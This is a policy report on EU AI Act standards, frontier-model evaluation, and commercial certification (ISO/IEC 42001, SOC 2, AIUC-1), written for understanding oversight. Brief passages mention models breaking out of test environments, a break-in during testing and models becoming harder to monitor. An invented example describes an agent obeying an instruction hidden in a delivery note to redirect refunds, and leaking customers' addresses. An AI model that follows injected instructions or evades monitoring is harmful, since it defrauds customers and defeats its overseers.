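Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A timeline published by the Council of the European Union shows that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if JTC 21 had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

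The first request went out more than a year before the act was final, so the experts worked from a text that could still change. They also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because it is organized mainly around a company's own objectives, while the act protects the people AI affects. Reaching wide agreement among experts from many countries also slowed the work.

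In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group, made up of experts already active in the committee, that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The bodies aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on October 14, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It covers the provider's quality management system, such as who approves a design change and which records the company keeps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated in announcing that "This standard changes everything". A company could follow EN 18286 carefully and still sell an inaccurate system, and the standards on risk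 management, cybersecurity and logging had not yet been published when it came out.

The Digital Omnibus then postponed the duties themselves, taking effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of them would have begun. It moved the start date for biometrics, hiring and the other listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers blamed late standards and member states that had not yet set up their authorities and assessment systems.

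The delay gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the maker of Shortlist launches it in November 2027 and does not change its design significantly, the company could sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

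### Whether standards bodies can settle questions of rights

A standard for Shortlist has to deal with discrimination, while a standard for kettles can rely on measurements of heat and electric current. JTC 21 could settle how to compare the program's errors for men and women, but deciding how large a difference is acceptable is a choice about people's rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that "a few large companies" dominate the AI standards work and that the public should know whom the experts work for. EU courts have held that harmonized standards form part of EU law, so the group wants them to meet EU rules on openness. In her letter opening the case, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho agreed that the standards bodies would have to make "broader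 discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials may attend the committee as non-voting observers. It checks that the finished standards match the law, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of those that do. It also said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Without such records, neither the Commission nor outsiders can easily check the charge of corporate dominance.

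There are still good reasons to involve standards bodies. Lawmakers could not write detailed test methods for every kind of AI and keep them current. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and someone whom Shortlist rejects unfairly can still sue under discrimination law. A cautious standard could require the provider to measure differences between groups, explain them and justify its limit. But the provider would then set the limit, and so would decide the rights question instead of the standards committee.

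The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration. She still asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' employers and clients would be an easy first step and would not slow the drafting much. It would not make participation affordable for small groups. That problem is probably harder, because the work takes years and relies mostly on people whose employers pay for their time.

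### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The requirement to use an outside evaluator comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, and not from the act itself.

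Under the Code, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security. The provider must give them enough access, information and time, and may not log or analyze their test runs without permission. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. METR had ten to test Claude Mythos 5.1, although other evaluators may have had longer.

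A provider does not need outside evaluators in two situations. In the first, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The provider has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would increase the risk. This exemption avoids repeating a long evaluation for a minor update. But the provider makes the comparison itself, and a benchmark of dangerous knowledge may not detect a new tendency to break out of a test environment.

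In the second situation, the provider has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but a provider could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The provider must justify the absence of outside evaluators in a report to the AI Office, which could compare the explanation with what evaluators say they were offered. The public may see only a summary of that report.

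OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the act. Signing the Code gives a company weaker protection than following a harmonized standard, because signing does not create a presumption of conformity.

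### The Commission's tests and inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may hire outside experts and demand access through an API or to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can restrict the model or order the provider to withdraw it. METR, which works inside Anthropic, also has a small contract with the AI Office, so the Commission will need to check for conflicts of interest when it picks experts.

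The 2026 agent incidents gave the AI Office its first major case. The office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

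*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission could open formal cases in December, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) says the decision may slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

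Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies at all. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, partly with models never meant for release. The exemption should be weaker for a model that was already on sale, and the Commission can argue that duties to manage systemic risk continue throughout a model's life. The difficulty comes from the product-safety method, which assumes that a product can hurt outsiders only after someone sells it.

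The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, three advocacy groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The power to evaluate models would let the AI Office check some of these claims, but only if it has enough skilled staff, who are as scarce in Brussels as in Washington.

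### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, sell related services to the company around the time of the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

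Most of the first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, the consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a young company that specializes in auditing AI, audited Wikipedia. The auditors reported breaches at several platforms, including X. Some declined to reach a conclusion on the most disputed duties, which the Commission was already investigating.

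The auditors reached a separate conclusion on each duty, but under the Commission's rules a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 duties would have only a 13% chance of avoiding a negative opinion, assuming the results were independent. A platform with one small lapse therefore receives the same overall opinion as one that fails half its duties.

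The auditors' methods also differed. The large accounting firms used ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts, while auditors from outside the profession could use other methods. The DSA requires platforms to act in a "timely" or "diligent" way without defining those terms precisely. Platforms gave the auditors their own benchmarks for such terms, and the auditors often relied on them. One platform might consider a complaint handled on time if it took a day and another if it took a week, and both could pass. The rules specified the form of the opinion and how to analyze audit risk, but this did not make the results comparable.

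The audits still made each platform describe its controls to an outsider and respond to criticism, but they did not replace a regulator. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, two years after opening the case. The Digital Omnibus now makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into very large platforms. Weaknesses in these audits will therefore carry over to AI oversight unless the methods improve.

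### Whether other countries will follow the EU

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the EU often follow its rules everywhere, because making a separate European product costs more. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, since a developer would rather not train a separate model for Europe. If outside evaluators examine a model to satisfy the Code, users in Chicago benefit too, and the developer could give the same report to its Illinois auditor.

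Some EU requirements already resemble those elsewhere. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories to the Code must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. A company could use the same internal controls, checking teams and board oversight for both the Code and the White House accord. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the AI Act in placing extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical care.

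BSI, Britain's standards body, has also adopted EN 18286 as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). This is limited evidence of support for common standards, because BSI still belongs to CEN and CENELEC and normally adopts their standards. Adoption makes the text easy for British companies to use, but no British law gives them a presumption of conformity for using it.

Developers can vary safeguards and product features by region more easily than training. They can switch off a feature in Europe or delay its launch there, as Meta did with some models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Governments are also choosing different approaches. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU, having failed to persuade Donald Trump, renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections.

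The delays have also hurt the EU's case. When IFRS spread from Europe, most of the standards were already written, but a country copying the AI Act's certification system today would find one cited standard, on quality management, and no completed assessments under the high-risk rules. It could more easily borrow the Code's terms for outside evaluators. Frontier developers have already signed these terms, and they do not depend on the missing standards. The act also allows assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU to work as notified bodies, so a foreign laboratory could test for the European market even if its own government never adopted the AI Act.

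## Commercial certificates for AI systems

The laws on outside testing are little help to a bank or shop buying an AI customer-service agent. Such an agent usually falls outside the EU's high-risk rules, and the Illinois act requires audits of only the largest frontier developers. The buyer therefore has to ask the seller for evidence, and sellers increasingly respond with a certificate or an auditor's report.

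| Standard | What the assessor examines | Who does it | How often | What a good result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | A certification body | Full audit every three years, shorter ones each year | How well any particular AI system behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certification body is fit to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | A national accreditation body | Regular reassessments | Anything about a particular AI company |
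| SOC 2 | A company's controls over its systems and customers' data | A licensed accounting firm | Usually every year | Whether an AI agent gives correct or safe answers |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the safeguards around it | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the other evidence | Audit every year, tests every quarter | How the agent behaves with other tools or after an update |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the firms that certify it

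ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A company that follows it must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and check regularly whether its measures work. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The company can leave out controls that don't apply, but must explain why in a document that the auditor reads.

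The auditor first reviews the company's documents, then returns to interview staff and look for records showing that they follow the documented procedures. The certificate lasts three years if the company passes the yearly checks. As with an Illinois audit, the company sets many of its own objectives, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both pass.

Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and nothing in the standard stops an unqualified firm from selling them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, deals with this by requiring certification bodies to use auditors who understand AI and to give each audit enough time. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certification bodies. The audit firm Schellman was the first that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and others have followed, including Aprio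 (CPA Practice Advisor, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026). Buyers can look for the accreditor's mark to distinguish an accredited firm's certificate from an unaccredited firm's, which can look much the same.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is older and has a much larger market. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, established SOC reports in 2011 for companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers. An accountant can examine such a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked, typically over three to twelve months, so it is much more useful to a buyer.

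A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. It describes the tests and their results, including controls that failed, and only customers and others who know enough about the system may read it. A careful buyer can learn more from it than from a certificate on a website. But an accountant doesn't have to test an AI agent's responses to confirm that only authorized staff can change its instructions.

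In October, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA had opened a public consultation, running until January 15, 2027, on changes to its SOC 2 criteria. KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. This would probably improve the checks on how companies control their AI systems, but SOC 2 would still not test what those systems do.

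### AIUC-1 and its link to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance start-up that helped fund AVERI, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultant's sales listing. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. For example, a company must have third parties test at least every three months whether its agent produces harmful answers or strays outside its intended job, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

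Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months. KPMG, which has had one of its own AI agents certified, says the legal AI company Harvey and the coding company Cursor are also certified.

Certification can also make an agent insurable. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs got what AIUC called the first insurance policy for an AI agent. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. Traditional insurers back the policy.

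Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even an agent that resisted all 5,000 could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. That would mean up to 600 failures in a million similar attacks, and real attackers would also try new methods.

Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit and with which tools. He advises buyers to check the exact model version and tools the certificate covers, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He also warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society.

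On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine. Desai calls it promising, but her firm, Schellman, was the first AIUC-1 auditor and stands to gain from it.

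The combination would give a buyer information about both data security and the agent's behavior. It would also bring in accountants, whom state boards can discipline for poor work. Neither half includes an audit of how the company manages AI as a whole, so some buyers will still want ISO/IEC 42001. Some sellers already hold all three. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes one that sells AI agents to auditors.

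### One agent that passes and fails

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells Parcelmate, an invented agent that answers questions for online shops. It can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200.

The company first applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditors read its AI policy and its list of risks, one of which is that Parcelmate might send a refund to the wrong person. The head of support is responsible for that risk, and the company's procedure is to run 50 scripted conversations every month. According to the records, staff ran the test in each of the past six months and Parcelmate passed every time. The auditors also follow one customer complaint from arrival to repair. They find that two employees have missed their training. The company corrects this and gets the certificate.

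AIUC's testers then attack the agent. In 100 conversations, they hide an instruction in an order's delivery note, saying that a manager has approved a refund to a different card. Parcelmate reads the note while looking up the order and sends the money in 14 cases. In another 200 conversations, the testers pretend to be a customer's relative. Parcelmate reveals the customer's address three times, and it fails the testing overall.

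Both results are reasonable. The company did what its procedure required, but all 50 of its scripts involved honest customers. An ISO auditor who knew about hidden instructions might have objected, which is why the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 matter. Adding scripts with hidden instructions would have helped only partly, because if Parcelmate reveals an address in 1.5% of such attacks, a test with 50 of them has a 47% chance of finding no leaks.

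The company restricts the refund tool to the card used for the original order, fixes the address leak and passes a second test. Two weeks later it switches Parcelmate to a newer model, which reveals addresses again. The next quarterly test may catch this, but customers' addresses could be exposed for more than two months before then. A shop might also let Parcelmate change delivery addresses, which no one has tested.

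Conversely, a well-built agent could pass the AIUC-1 tests even if the company that built it could not reliably keep track of its other AI systems. AIUC-1 has some requirements on accountability, but an ISO audit covers much more of the company. The audit firm Sensiba says the two overlap mainly in governance and data security, so a company certified under one can reuse some of its evidence for the other.

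### Britain's roadmap

Governments have also tried to develop this market. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that specialize in third-party work were a small part of this sector. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to using AI. Ten months earlier, its estimate for 2035 was about £6.5 billion, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

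The department found that buyers could not easily judge the quality of assurance, that too few people had the right mix of skills, and that assessors often could not get the information they needed about a system. It also wanted more research into new ways of testing.

The department thought it was too early to address the first problem by certifying assessors, because the standards they would have to follow were still immature and a certificate might have meant little. It considered registering individual professionals a promising later step. It planned to start with a group of experts who would write a voluntary code of ethics, then work out which skills assessors need and what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million innovation fund.

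Britain has since changed government, and the official website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024–2026 Starmer government. The website labels policy papers this way after any change of government, so the label does not mean that ministers have dropped the plan. Commercial certification has begun before a profession has formed. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers British companies a certificate under AIUC's rules, and AIUC decides which auditors are competent.

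### Singapore's pilot and a prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Singapore began with practical tests in February 2025, when its digital regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which the regulator had set up, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot, which did not issue certificates, paired 17 organizations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testers to learn how to test real applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarizing medical reports.

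The report, published that May, had four main findings. The risks worth testing depended heavily on the application's purpose. Almost nobody had suitable test data at the start, so testers and users had to create it. Checking only the final answer was often not enough, because an application might search documents, call a tool and then write a reply, and an error could start at any step. AI models could help grade the results, but only with careful design and human checks. The joint government tests later supported this last finding. Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent testing program in July 2025.

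The first two findings suggest that a tester needs to design much of the work around the application, which would make it hard to have one certificate for every AI product. The AI evaluator Rumman Chowdhury likewise says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she has to help every client define a good result, because no clear standards exist. Tailoring tests this way makes them more relevant, but it is slow and makes the results from two firms hard to compare.

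Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a middle course, with a fixed process that assessors can apply to very different systems. Their prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- a set of interview questions for each group involved
- a scale for rating how closely the system follows good practice
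- a template for the final report, adapted from business accounting

The researchers tried the process on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and they interviewed experts about it. They report early evidence that the process is usable in different organizations and finds problems specific to each system. Two cases are enough to show that the process can work in practice, but to show that it is reliable, two separate teams would have to assess the same system and give it similar ratings.

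### Whether insurers will choose good standards

AIUC's founders argue that insurers have the right incentives to set standards because they lose money when a bad product passes. Fortune (2025) quotes co-founder Rune Kvist as saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." This is only half right, because although insurers fund well-known crash tests in the United States, carmakers also run their own and certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety rules. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, goes further than Kvist and writes that "the premium becomes the audit", since nobody can use an agent that nobody will insure.

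The best precedent for commercial AI certificates is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers worried about the new electric wiring. It tested products for years before it published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, and UL sent inspectors to their factories to check that the products had not changed. Manufacturers found it hard to do without UL's mark, partly because local building inspectors and large buyers asked for it. UL's history supports the idea that insurers can create good standards before governments do. But UL served many insurers and did not sell insurance itself, and fires were common enough for insurers to see which products caused them.

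AIUC, by contrast, writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that helped develop AIUC-1, AIUC's team also finds gaps in a company's safeguards and helps fix them before the audit, so AIUC later tests safeguards it helped fix. Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuer-paid credit ratings.

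The founders reply that AIUC would lose money directly from claims on certified agents. How much it would lose depends on the contracts. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer. If the partner pays most of the claims, AIUC's main risk is eventually losing the partner, which is a weaker incentive than paying the claims itself. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how much its insurers pay out.

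Insurers will also be slow to learn how often certified agents cause large claims. Suppose an insurer covers 200 certified agents, each with a 1% chance of a large claim in a year. It should expect two claims, but has a 13% chance of seeing none. If it had estimated the risk at 0.5%, two claims would not prove the estimate wrong, because two or more would occur 26% of the time at that rate. Many agents run on the same few models, so a single flaw could produce dozens of claims at once. In 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they did not yet trust their estimates.

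Insurance is likely to work best for frequent losses with a measurable cost, such as leaked customer records. Cyber insurers provide some evidence for this. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many refused to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. But an insurer has little reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as a chatbot giving thousands of people slightly bad advice, and limited reason to care about a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed the policy limit.

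### Lenient certifiers and competing labels

The history of SOC 2 casts doubt on whether buyers would select good standards by rejecting weak certificates. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 results in weeks or even hours. They are not accounting firms, so they refer clients to firms that can sign the reports, and some advertise thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman says that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo.

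O'Brien's employer competes with those cheaper firms. The vendors are also right that their software saves work, since it can collect records directly from a client's systems. But the incentive he describes is real. Many companies want a report only because a contract requires one, and the customer may file it unread. A lenient accountant then suits both sides until something goes wrong. SOC 2 has had this problem despite professional standards, licensed examiners and peer review, and AIUC-1 has existed for only about a year. The AICPA is considering a quality mark for firms that do SOC work, which would give buyers another label to understand.

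Plenty of certificates already exist, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry of cloud and AI providers. The registry makes it easier to see which certificates a company holds, but buyers still have to know that one covers the company's management and another covers a single agent. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients have no good way to tell which assessors are competent. He would build an accreditation system first. AIUC approves the auditors for AIUC-1, but an outside accreditor could do this instead, as ANAB and UKAS do for ISO/IEC 42001.

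### The cost to small firms

Each certificate takes about the same staff time to organize whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand. If all three cost $90,000 a year (an invented figure), a start-up with $1.5 million in sales would spend 6% of its revenue on them, while a company with $500 million would spend about 0.02%. Large buyers that ask for every certificate could therefore shut out small sellers whose products are just as safe. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market, and says the requirements should match the risk.

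Keeping certificates affordable for small firms conflicts with the need for rigor, because these firms can afford only the cheap, standardized reports that worry accountants. One way to reduce the conflict is to vary the depth of the test. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours could have a short yearly test, while one that can move money would need quarterly simulated attacks. Another way is to let a seller submit the same evidence for several certificates. A small company would then have to document its data controls only once, if auditors and buyers agreed to accept the shared file.
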